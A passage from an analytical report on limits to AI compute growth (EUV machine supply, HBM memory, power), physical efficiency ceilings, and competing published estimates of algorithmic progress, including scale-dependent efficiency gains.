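Growth in the stock will therefore slow a little even if sales keep their current pace, so that slowdown doesn't indicate a new shortage.

Computation has also kept getting cheaper, as Sutton's argument requires. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, compared with the 30 percent in Epoch's analysis of how long the leading developers can keep expanding. At 49 percent, falling prices account for about 44 percent of the growth in new compute on a log scale, and spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to supply the rest. Performance per dollar barely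 changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

New designs can also raise supply suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

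### Why inference capacity grew faster than raw compute

Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference is largely because a chip generating text often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

A chip with roughly the H100's specifications can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, so it can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To generate one token for one user, it reads each of the model's parameters from memory and performs about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter is one byte, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

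Serving many users at once reduces the time a chip's arithmetic units spend waiting for memory, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for every user. But it has to read the stored record of each user's input separately, and that record is large for a coding agent with a long input. In that case, faster memory lets the same arithmetic units produce more text.

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. This is close to the growth in inference capacity, though the figures cover different periods. Connections between chips have also improved, and Nvidia now links 72 processors in one rack so they can share the work of running a large model. In Dylan Patel's comparison, Blackwell chips had about 20 times the throughput of the earlier Hopper generation on two large Chinese models at the same response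 speed, although they were only two or three times as fast at arithmetic.

Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates developers' capacity to serve customers. The benefit for training is smaller, because a training run processes many tokens at once and makes fuller use of the arithmetic units. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model must generate many attempts to learn from. The gain also depends on HBM, the component in shortest supply.

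### A ceiling set by EUV machines

Dylan Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI chips in 2028 or 2029. He estimates that filling one gigawatt of data center capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 for memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million passes.

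One machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes.

A gigawatt of chips a year therefore needs 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines, which he rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and perhaps 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

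At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Even with no improvement in efficiency, 200 gigawatts could power about 180 million, nine times as many as manufacturers had sold in total by then. Sam Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt a week would use about a quarter of those 200 gigawatts in a year.

The ceiling counts every machine as making AI chips, though Dylan Patel himself says some will keep making chips for phones and PCs. It also includes machines that ASML will deliver during 2030, although customers need many months to reassemble and test each one. The table below counts only machines delivered before each year begins. It starts from 275 machines and is based on a steady rise in ASML's output.

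The last column estimates how much power the new chips would need if growth continued. It starts from Dylan Patel's figure for US data center capacity added in 2026, about 20 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, so compute per watt has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If new compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the power it needs will grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

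| Year | EUV machines at start of year | Gigawatts of chips if all serve AI | Gigawatts if half serve AI | Gigawatts needed at current growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 79 | 39 | 20 |
| 2027 | 345 | 99 | 49 | 36 |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 | 61 | 65 |
| 2029 | 512 | 146 | 73 | 117 |
| 2030 | 605 | 173 | 86 | 210 |

The need for new chips passes the limit in 2028 if AI gets half of the machines' time, and in 2030 if it gets all of it. Including other countries would bring these dates forward by a little less than a year, to 2027 and 2029, if the United States keeps receiving 72 percent of AI compute, its share since 2022. Dylan Patel's forecast of 2028 or 2029 falls within this range. All these dates depend on current growth continuing.

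New compute would keep growing at the ceiling, but more slowly. By 2030 the number of EUV machines would still be rising by about 18 percent a year, and each gigawatt of chips would do more calculation than the year before. If compute per watt kept improving 1.4 times a year and later chips needed no more EUV passes per gigawatt than Rubin, new compute would grow about 1.7 times a year, compared with 2.5 now.

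Factory capacity could limit production before the machines do. Making 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips would take about 12 million advanced wafers a year, more than three and a half times the 2025 supply. It would also take 34 million memory wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month, and no company yet makes a million wafers a month with any single manufacturing process. The 200-gigawatt figure is therefore better read as an upper bound on what the machines allow than as a production forecast.

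Other assumptions make the ceiling too low. Dylan Patel ignored improvements in machine speed to keep the arithmetic simple, but ASML is developing a light source with twice the power. If machines processed 50 percent more wafers an hour, the half-share limit for 2030 would rise from 86 to 130 gigawatts. Memory makers are also developing DRAM with vertically stacked cells, which would produce far more bits per EUV pass, but they don't expect it until around the end of the decade.

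Manufacturers can make 7-nanometer chips without EUV, but going back to them would help less than their arithmetic speed alone suggests. Each older chip does less, so a model has to run across more of them, and sending data between chips is slow. Dylan Patel thinks developers might still use them if they became desperate for compute.

The supply of EUV machines is limited because ASML depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, including Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in small numbers to extraordinary precision. Training people to do such work takes years. Many suppliers also doubted that demand would grow as much as AI companies predicted, so they planned for smaller increases. Money is a poor explanation for the limit, because AI companies could afford to pay ASML much more. The three and a half machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt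 itself costs about $50 billion.

Outsiders can check the division but not most of the numbers that go into it. Those numbers come from SemiAnalysis's tracking of factories and equipment. The company sells this data, and predictions of a shortage make it more valuable. When Dwarkesh Patel asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, the answer was "Buy my data." Still, ASML's slow growth is a sound reason to expect some limit, because no other company can supply the machines.

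### Whether power or chips run out first

Every new chip also needs electricity. In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the chips it covered needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. By July, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

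Power seemed to be the tighter limit in 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said late that year that his problem was a lack of powered buildings for his chips. Grid operators can take years to connect a very large customer, and gas turbine makers have long backlogs. Google has paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Several cloud companies were behind schedule on new data centers in early 2026.

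A developer that cannot get a grid connection can generate power on site. Large turbines are the most efficient, but smaller industrial ones also work and are easier to find. On-site power costs more than grid power, but AI companies can afford it. Drawing a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost about $0.9 billion at 10 cents each. Renting a gigawatt of AI compute costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only 7 to 9 percent.

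Dylan Patel considers power a much easier problem than chips. He points out that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two or three years. The difference is smaller for the largest sites, because a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. But many companies can build data centers and power plants in parallel, while only a few can make advanced chips.

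The evidence from late 2026 favors him for the next year or two. Nvidia blamed its suppliers for the sales it could not make, and SK hynix expects the power capacity that cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, slightly faster than the 1.8-fold annual growth in the table above. SK hynix benefits from optimism about memory demand, but its customers would have little reason to sign five-year contracts for HBM if they expected to lack the power to run the chips.

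By 2030 the balance could change again, with power and EUV machines becoming scarce at about the same time. The last column of the table adds up to about 450 gigawatts of new US data center capacity in five years. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that all the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. That forecast is old for this industry and may well prove too low. Even so, on-site turbines can cover a gap of a few gigawatts, but it would be harder to supply several times more electricity than energy planners expected.

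### What physics allows

For decades, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. Each shrink lowered the voltage a transistor needed, so engineers could fit more transistors into the same area without using more power. This stopped in the mid-2000s, when the voltage could not fall much further without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off. Shrinking still helps, but each new generation costs more and saves less energy than earlier ones did.

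AI chips have kept improving quickly partly because designers switched to shorter numbers, which need simpler circuits and less memory traffic. Nvidia optimized its A100 for 16-bit numbers, Hopper for 8-bit numbers and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit ones. This source of progress will soon run out, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more before they reach 1 bit, and models lose accuracy as the numbers get shorter.

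Moving data is a harder problem, because it takes both time and energy. By Dylan Patel's figures, data can move within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. Designers try to keep data close to the calculation by putting more silicon into each package. Blackwell joins two processors in one package, and Nvidia plans to join four in Rubin Ultra. But larger packages are harder to cool, and the wiring at their edges still has to carry all the data that enters or leaves.

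In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time, measured in 4-bit operations per joule. This was their central estimate, based on the energy needed to switch transistors, send signals along wires and make up for leakage. If efficiency kept improving at the recent pace of 1.4 times a year, chips would reach that limit by the late 2030s. The estimate is very uncertain because it assumes values for the smallest practical transistor and wire that nobody has yet reached in a product.

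Thermodynamics sets a more fundamental limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, however good the chip. Real transistors use far more energy than this, partly because their signals must be strong enough to stand out from random thermal motion. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory go below the limit, but nobody has built one that could compete with an AI chip.

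The physical limit also applies only to calculation per unit of electricity. A developer with chips at that limit could still double its compute by doubling the number of chips and the power to run them, and manufacturing could get cheaper. Unlike the physical limit, the limits expected before 2030 can be eased with time and investment, by building more clean rooms, EUV machines and power plants. But even a two-year delay at today's growth rate would leave developers with less than a fifth of the new compute they would otherwise have bought in a given year.

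## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

A two-year delay in chip supply would leave developers with roughly one-sixth of the new compute they would otherwise have had. If their methods become 10 times as efficient every year, nine or ten months of software progress would make up for that loss. If efficiency only doubles each year, it would take more than two and a half years. Published estimates of the annual rate include both of these figures, and several fall outside the range between them.

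### Two ways of measuring software progress

The simpler way to measure this rate is to track the least training compute any model has used to reach a fixed test score. A researcher chooses a score, lists the models that reached it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The slope of a line through the remaining models, with compute on a log scale plotted against release date, is the rate of progress at that score.

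Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. He took most of his compute figures from Epoch AI's database and his scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of 10 benchmarks, and drew a separate line for each of 12 scores. The median rate was 16-fold a year. His weighted average was nearly 60-fold, largely because of the line for a score of 45, where the compute needed fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year. That line is based on six models released within seven months. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold.

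The other way is to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on compute and date. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI did this for 231 language models. It assumed that methods improve at a steady exponential rate, and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. A yearly gain of g corresponds to a halving time of

12 × ln 2 / ln g months,

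so a gain of 3 times a year means that the compute needed halves every 7.6 months.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users, and most benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two, once models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that

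score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Many models had taken several of the same tests, so the researchers could look for the values that best matched 1,324 known scores.

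They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the members of each family with the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Matching a year's rise in b with compute alone would require multiplying F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

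*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's measurements of the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In two families of models, models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. Task length was growing about 3.3-fold a year, which at that ratio requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Physical compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 a year for better methods.

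### The estimates

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Loss, before post-training | 3× | 1.5–64× | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Length of tasks | 3.5× | 2–37× | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16× | 2–200× | 3.0 months |
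| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2–50× | 3.6 months |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mostly the compute to run a model | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 9.0 months |

Post-training means the stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, that come after a model has learned from a large body of text. The ranges are not all of the same kind. Scher's, for example, is an 80 percent range around his overall guess of 20, which also draws on other people's work. Anson Ho's later summary gives 2 as the lower end for *A Rosetta Stone*.

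Epoch AI's 2024 study originally gave a much narrower range, with halving times of 5 to 14 months, or gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. A recalculation with updated data raised the upper end to 64. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, still gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which makes the rate look better established than it is.

Tadepalli's figure of about 2.5-fold a year is the newest, but it is an average of older results. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, which is about 3.2-fold a year. The other half is split equally among Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, a similar one for computer vision, and a very low one that counts only gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. Without the very low estimate, the average would be about 3-fold a year.

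Ho calls the evidence for any particular number "pretty shoddy". His own guess is higher than most, partly because it includes post-training, which the older data mostly leave out. Still, researchers using quite different methods have found that the compute needed falls several-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods between early 2023 and late 2024, which also works out to about 3.5 times a year.

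### Why the ranges are so wide

Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it. Errors are especially harmful when a researcher is looking for the model that needed the least compute, because a model whose compute is greatly underestimated can wrongly appear to be that model. A few such errors led an early version of Scher's analysis to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about 200-fold a year.

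There are also few models to compare, so a difference in efficiency between two companies can look like a trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two releases would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year, when OpenAI was simply more efficient than xAI. One critic thought that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had inflated Scher's results in the same way. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16.

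Statistical models also rely on little data. In the *Rosetta Stone* calculation, k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in it have large effects on the result. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a gain of 20 times. Each family has only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

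Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection, that the 2024 study assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with better methods also use more compute, the model can attribute gains from those methods to compute. Other patterns would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, a difference large enough to matter. Ho, the study's first author, accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, which on a log scale would reduce a threefold annual gain to 13 percent a year.

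Newer models may also score higher partly because they were tuned for the benchmarks or because test questions leaked into their training data. Either would make software progress look faster than it is. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly for this, because models that do better on benchmarks usually do better at other tasks too.

### Reasoning models and the cost of running them

A comparison of individual models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach that level. By this estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or between 30 and 3,000 over about five years. OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a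 larger model, in which case its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train that larger model.

Part of the recent improvement came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Arden Berg found that on some benchmarks this was as big an improvement as the transformer. On tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, it was worth roughly 10 times the training compute. A gain like this can account for most of the improvement measured over a short period. If it arrived in a year when other advances gave a threefold improvement, that year's total would be 30-fold, and the next year's could fall back to threefold.

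Reasoning also shifts some of the compute from training to inference. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, a reasoning model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed was falling roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens for each answer. A developer that mainly lacked chips for serving customers could end up worse off with such a model.

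### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher measured only progress in reaching old capabilities with less compute, and he expects progress in reaching new capabilities with the same compute to occur at a different rate. To measure progress at the frontier directly, somebody would have to train a model with old methods and today's compute. Nobody spends that much money on an outdated method, so researchers usually train small models and extrapolate.

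Distillation is the clearest reason why catching up can be faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training compute, but it required BERT to exist already. As Ho points out, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without giving a 10²⁵ FLOP run any new ones. Followers also benefit from knowing that a capability is achievable, and often from knowing how to achieve it.

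Mertens and colleagues split the change in scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for two pairs of models. The first pair is the best model at the start of their data and the best at the end. The second shows how small a model could become and still reach a modest score. They measure the change in log-odds, so a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts the same as a rise from 73 to 88 percent.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Modest score: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
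|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Better methods cut the compute needed to reach the modest score 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, though starting from Llama 2 exaggerates compute's role. The compute figures for several of the large models are guesses by outsiders, but Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they left those guesses out.

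They also left out reasoning models, which provide the best evidence on the other side. On the *Rosetta Stone* scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of about a year of progress at the frontier, yet OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training. Better methods can therefore move the frontier without a larger final run, at least when a new technique brings a gain this large. However, GPT-5 reached its score by doing more calculation for each answer, and its development probably took more compute in total.

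Despite their argument, Scher and a critic made fairly similar forecasts of how little compute a later model would need to match an existing one. In September 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on a capability index after training on 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Their forecasts are easy to test if someone scores newer models on the same version of the index.

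### Steven Byrnes's lower estimate

Steven Byrnes thinks in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the learning algorithms themselves have improved far more slowly. He estimates that better algorithms, apart from the transformer and well-chosen settings for it, have cut training compute by less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Five smaller changes that other researchers tested contribute a further factor of less than 1.5, and he guesses a factor of 2 for everything they did not test.

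Byrnes counts other improvements separately. Engineers can make training code run faster, but only up to a point, since a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Better data has clearly helped, though he cannot say how much. He does not try to express reasoning or the ability to work with images as a reduction in compute. He attributes most of Epoch AI's eight-month halving time to two older changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

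He also doubts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year, and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, but slow connections between them cut its usage from 60 to 40 percent of their peak speed. Its engineers then raise output 1.5-fold by getting back to 60 percent. An analyst who credits them with that gain and also counts the new chips in full has counted the gain twice.

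As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, faster code 2.5 and better data 8. Without hardware, the factors multiply to 100, or about 1.9 times a year. Byrnes chose the factors to multiply to 600, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible.

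Several readers replied that Byrnes's list of algorithms was too short. One named more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the tests had not covered, including a training procedure called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 to about 10. Another objection is that reasoning should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it.

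The same commenter who listed the missing techniques pointed to Gopher, a model family that DeepMind described in 2021. Gopher matched the scores of two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that better data could explain this, since Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, but that better-tuned settings at DeepMind could also explain it. He did not consider it strong evidence for either side. Whatever the reason, the older models were more efficient, which is a problem for any method that uses release dates as a proxy for software quality.

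Another reader thought distillation could lower the cost of running models only once, when developers first adopted it. Byrnes answered that a small model keeps getting better as its teacher improves, so the savings continue. If he is right, further savings depend on someone continuing to train better large models.

Byrnes's estimate differs from the others largely because he leaves out gains from better data and faster code. These help a developer short of chips as much as a better learning algorithm does, so his 30 percent a year is too narrow a measure of the progress it could hope for. His point about ceilings matters more in a long shortage, when the easy fixes to inefficient code would run out.

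### Comparing software progress with chip growth

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, for a total of about 11-fold a year. Algorithms supply 45 percent of that growth on a log scale. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the share from algorithms is 32 percent when they improve 2-fold a year and 60 percent when they improve 10-fold.

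Estimates on Ho and colleagues' scale are similar. Their central estimate is that, with compute held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little more than half the 0.55 units a year for the frontier as a whole. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the frontier's rate.

These comparisons make it very likely that better methods have contributed a substantial part of recent progress. But they are misleading when they compare a rate for catching up with existing capabilities, such as Scher's 16-fold, with the growth of compute in the largest training runs. Even a perfect measurement of how fast methods improve at the frontier would not show how fast they would improve if chip growth stopped, because compute grew rapidly throughout the years the estimates cover. The estimates therefore include any gains that came from running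 new methods at larger scales or from having more chips for experiments.

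## Whether efficiency gains depend on ever larger training runs

If much of the measured software progress came from using new methods in ever larger training runs, a chip shortage that stopped the runs from growing would also stop part of that progress, even if researchers kept finding new methods just as quickly.

### Shifting a scaling curve and steepening it

A method that makes each FLOP do the work of three shifts the whole scaling curve, so its compute-equivalent gain is 3 at every scale. A method can also steepen the curve by raising the exponent b in the scaling law L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b). Suppose an old method has b = 0.05, a new one has b = 0.06, and they perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. To match the new method at a larger scale C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

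G(C) = (C / 10¹⁸)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C / 10¹⁸)^0.2

All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from shifting the curve | Gain from steepening it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3× | 1× |
| 10²⁰ | 3× | 2.5× |
| 10²² | 3× | 6.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 3× | 16× |
| 10²⁶ | 3× | 40× |

Steepening the curve is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its gain grows with the size of the training run. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year, this gain would rise 35 percent a year without any further discovery. An analyst who compared each year's models with the old method could easily mistake that rise for a series of new discoveries. If runs stopped growing at 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain would stay at 16-fold.

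### Taking language models apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which kind of improvement produced the 22,000-fold gain in language models' efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Epoch AI's 2024 study implies.

The researchers began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.44. Most other changes reduced it by a factor of less than 1.2.

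Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM (long short-term memory network) with the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a complete modern transformer with an LSTM. The components of a modern model suit one another, so an old part probably does more harm there than it did in an old model. Even with generous estimates from other research for better data, better tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total gain at this small scale was 76-fold, about 290 times too small.

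The researchers then trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar sizes, to see how the gap changed with compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements changed the exponent only slightly.

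### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Developers also changed how they divide compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. By their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or roughly threefold each for the same tenfold increase in compute. People call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's result partly to the small size of the models his team tested.

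Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much extra compute a developer would need if it followed Kaplan's rule instead of the newer Chinchilla rule, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. By their formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The saving grows with scale, but a developer that already follows the Chinchilla rule can't get any further saving from the switch. It is also unclear how many developers ever followed Kaplan's rule closely.

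Extending all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total, after rounding | 3,360× | 100% |

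The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the gain. The total equals about 2.1-fold a year and falls short of 22,000 by an unexplained factor of 6.5. Commentaries still quote 6,930 and 21,400 from earlier versions of the paper. Those versions differ partly because at least one extended the estimate to 2025; MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes that version.

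### Progress compared with what?

When the gain from an improvement varies with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, because the gap widens as compute increases. The same models remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout the series, so that comparison shows no progress.

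A developer short of chips already uses transformers, so their 352-fold advantage over LSTMs is almost no help in predicting how much better next year's methods will be than this year's at the compute it can get. Without the transformer, the gains in the table multiply to 9.6, or about 46 percent a year from 2017 to 2023. Without the Chinchilla correction as well, they multiply to 2.6, or 17 percent a year. These rates are far below the usual estimates of several-fold a year, though they leave out better data and all post-training improvements.

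Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* made a similar comparison in August 2026 using an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the total efficiency gain was 21,400-fold with growing compute, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The required compute therefore halved about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress since then at that fixed scale would have been much slower.

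Forethought adds that scale dependence could make future progress faster than the past suggests. Larger training runs make new kinds of improvement worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to look for methods that work best at the largest current scales. If training runs stopped growing, researchers could still search for such methods, though nobody knows how many there are.

### Weaknesses in the extrapolation

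The largest models in these experiments trained on roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Epoch AI called heroic. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across that range, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

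The gap between LSTMs and transformers also depends on the choice of LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that a redesigned LSTM, the xLSTM, reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same training compute. The older LSTM is still a fair baseline for 2012, when the xLSTM did not exist, but the result suggests that architectural changes can still bring gains without larger runs.

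Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. They also covered nothing after 2023, so they left out reasoning models and most of the growth of reinforcement learning. They measured loss on ordinary web text, which could change little even if a model became much better at programming or mathematics.

### Some gains grow with scale and others shrink

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues sorted well-known improvements into those that need large amounts of compute and those that work at any scale. They estimated each gain from published results, then tested five of the improvements on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

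| Improvement | Needs scale? | Estimate from published results | Test, 50 million parameters | Test, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization | No | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
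| FlashAttention | No | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | No | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention reduces the memory needed to run a model. FlashAttention saves time but not FLOP, because it does the same arithmetic with less waiting for memory.

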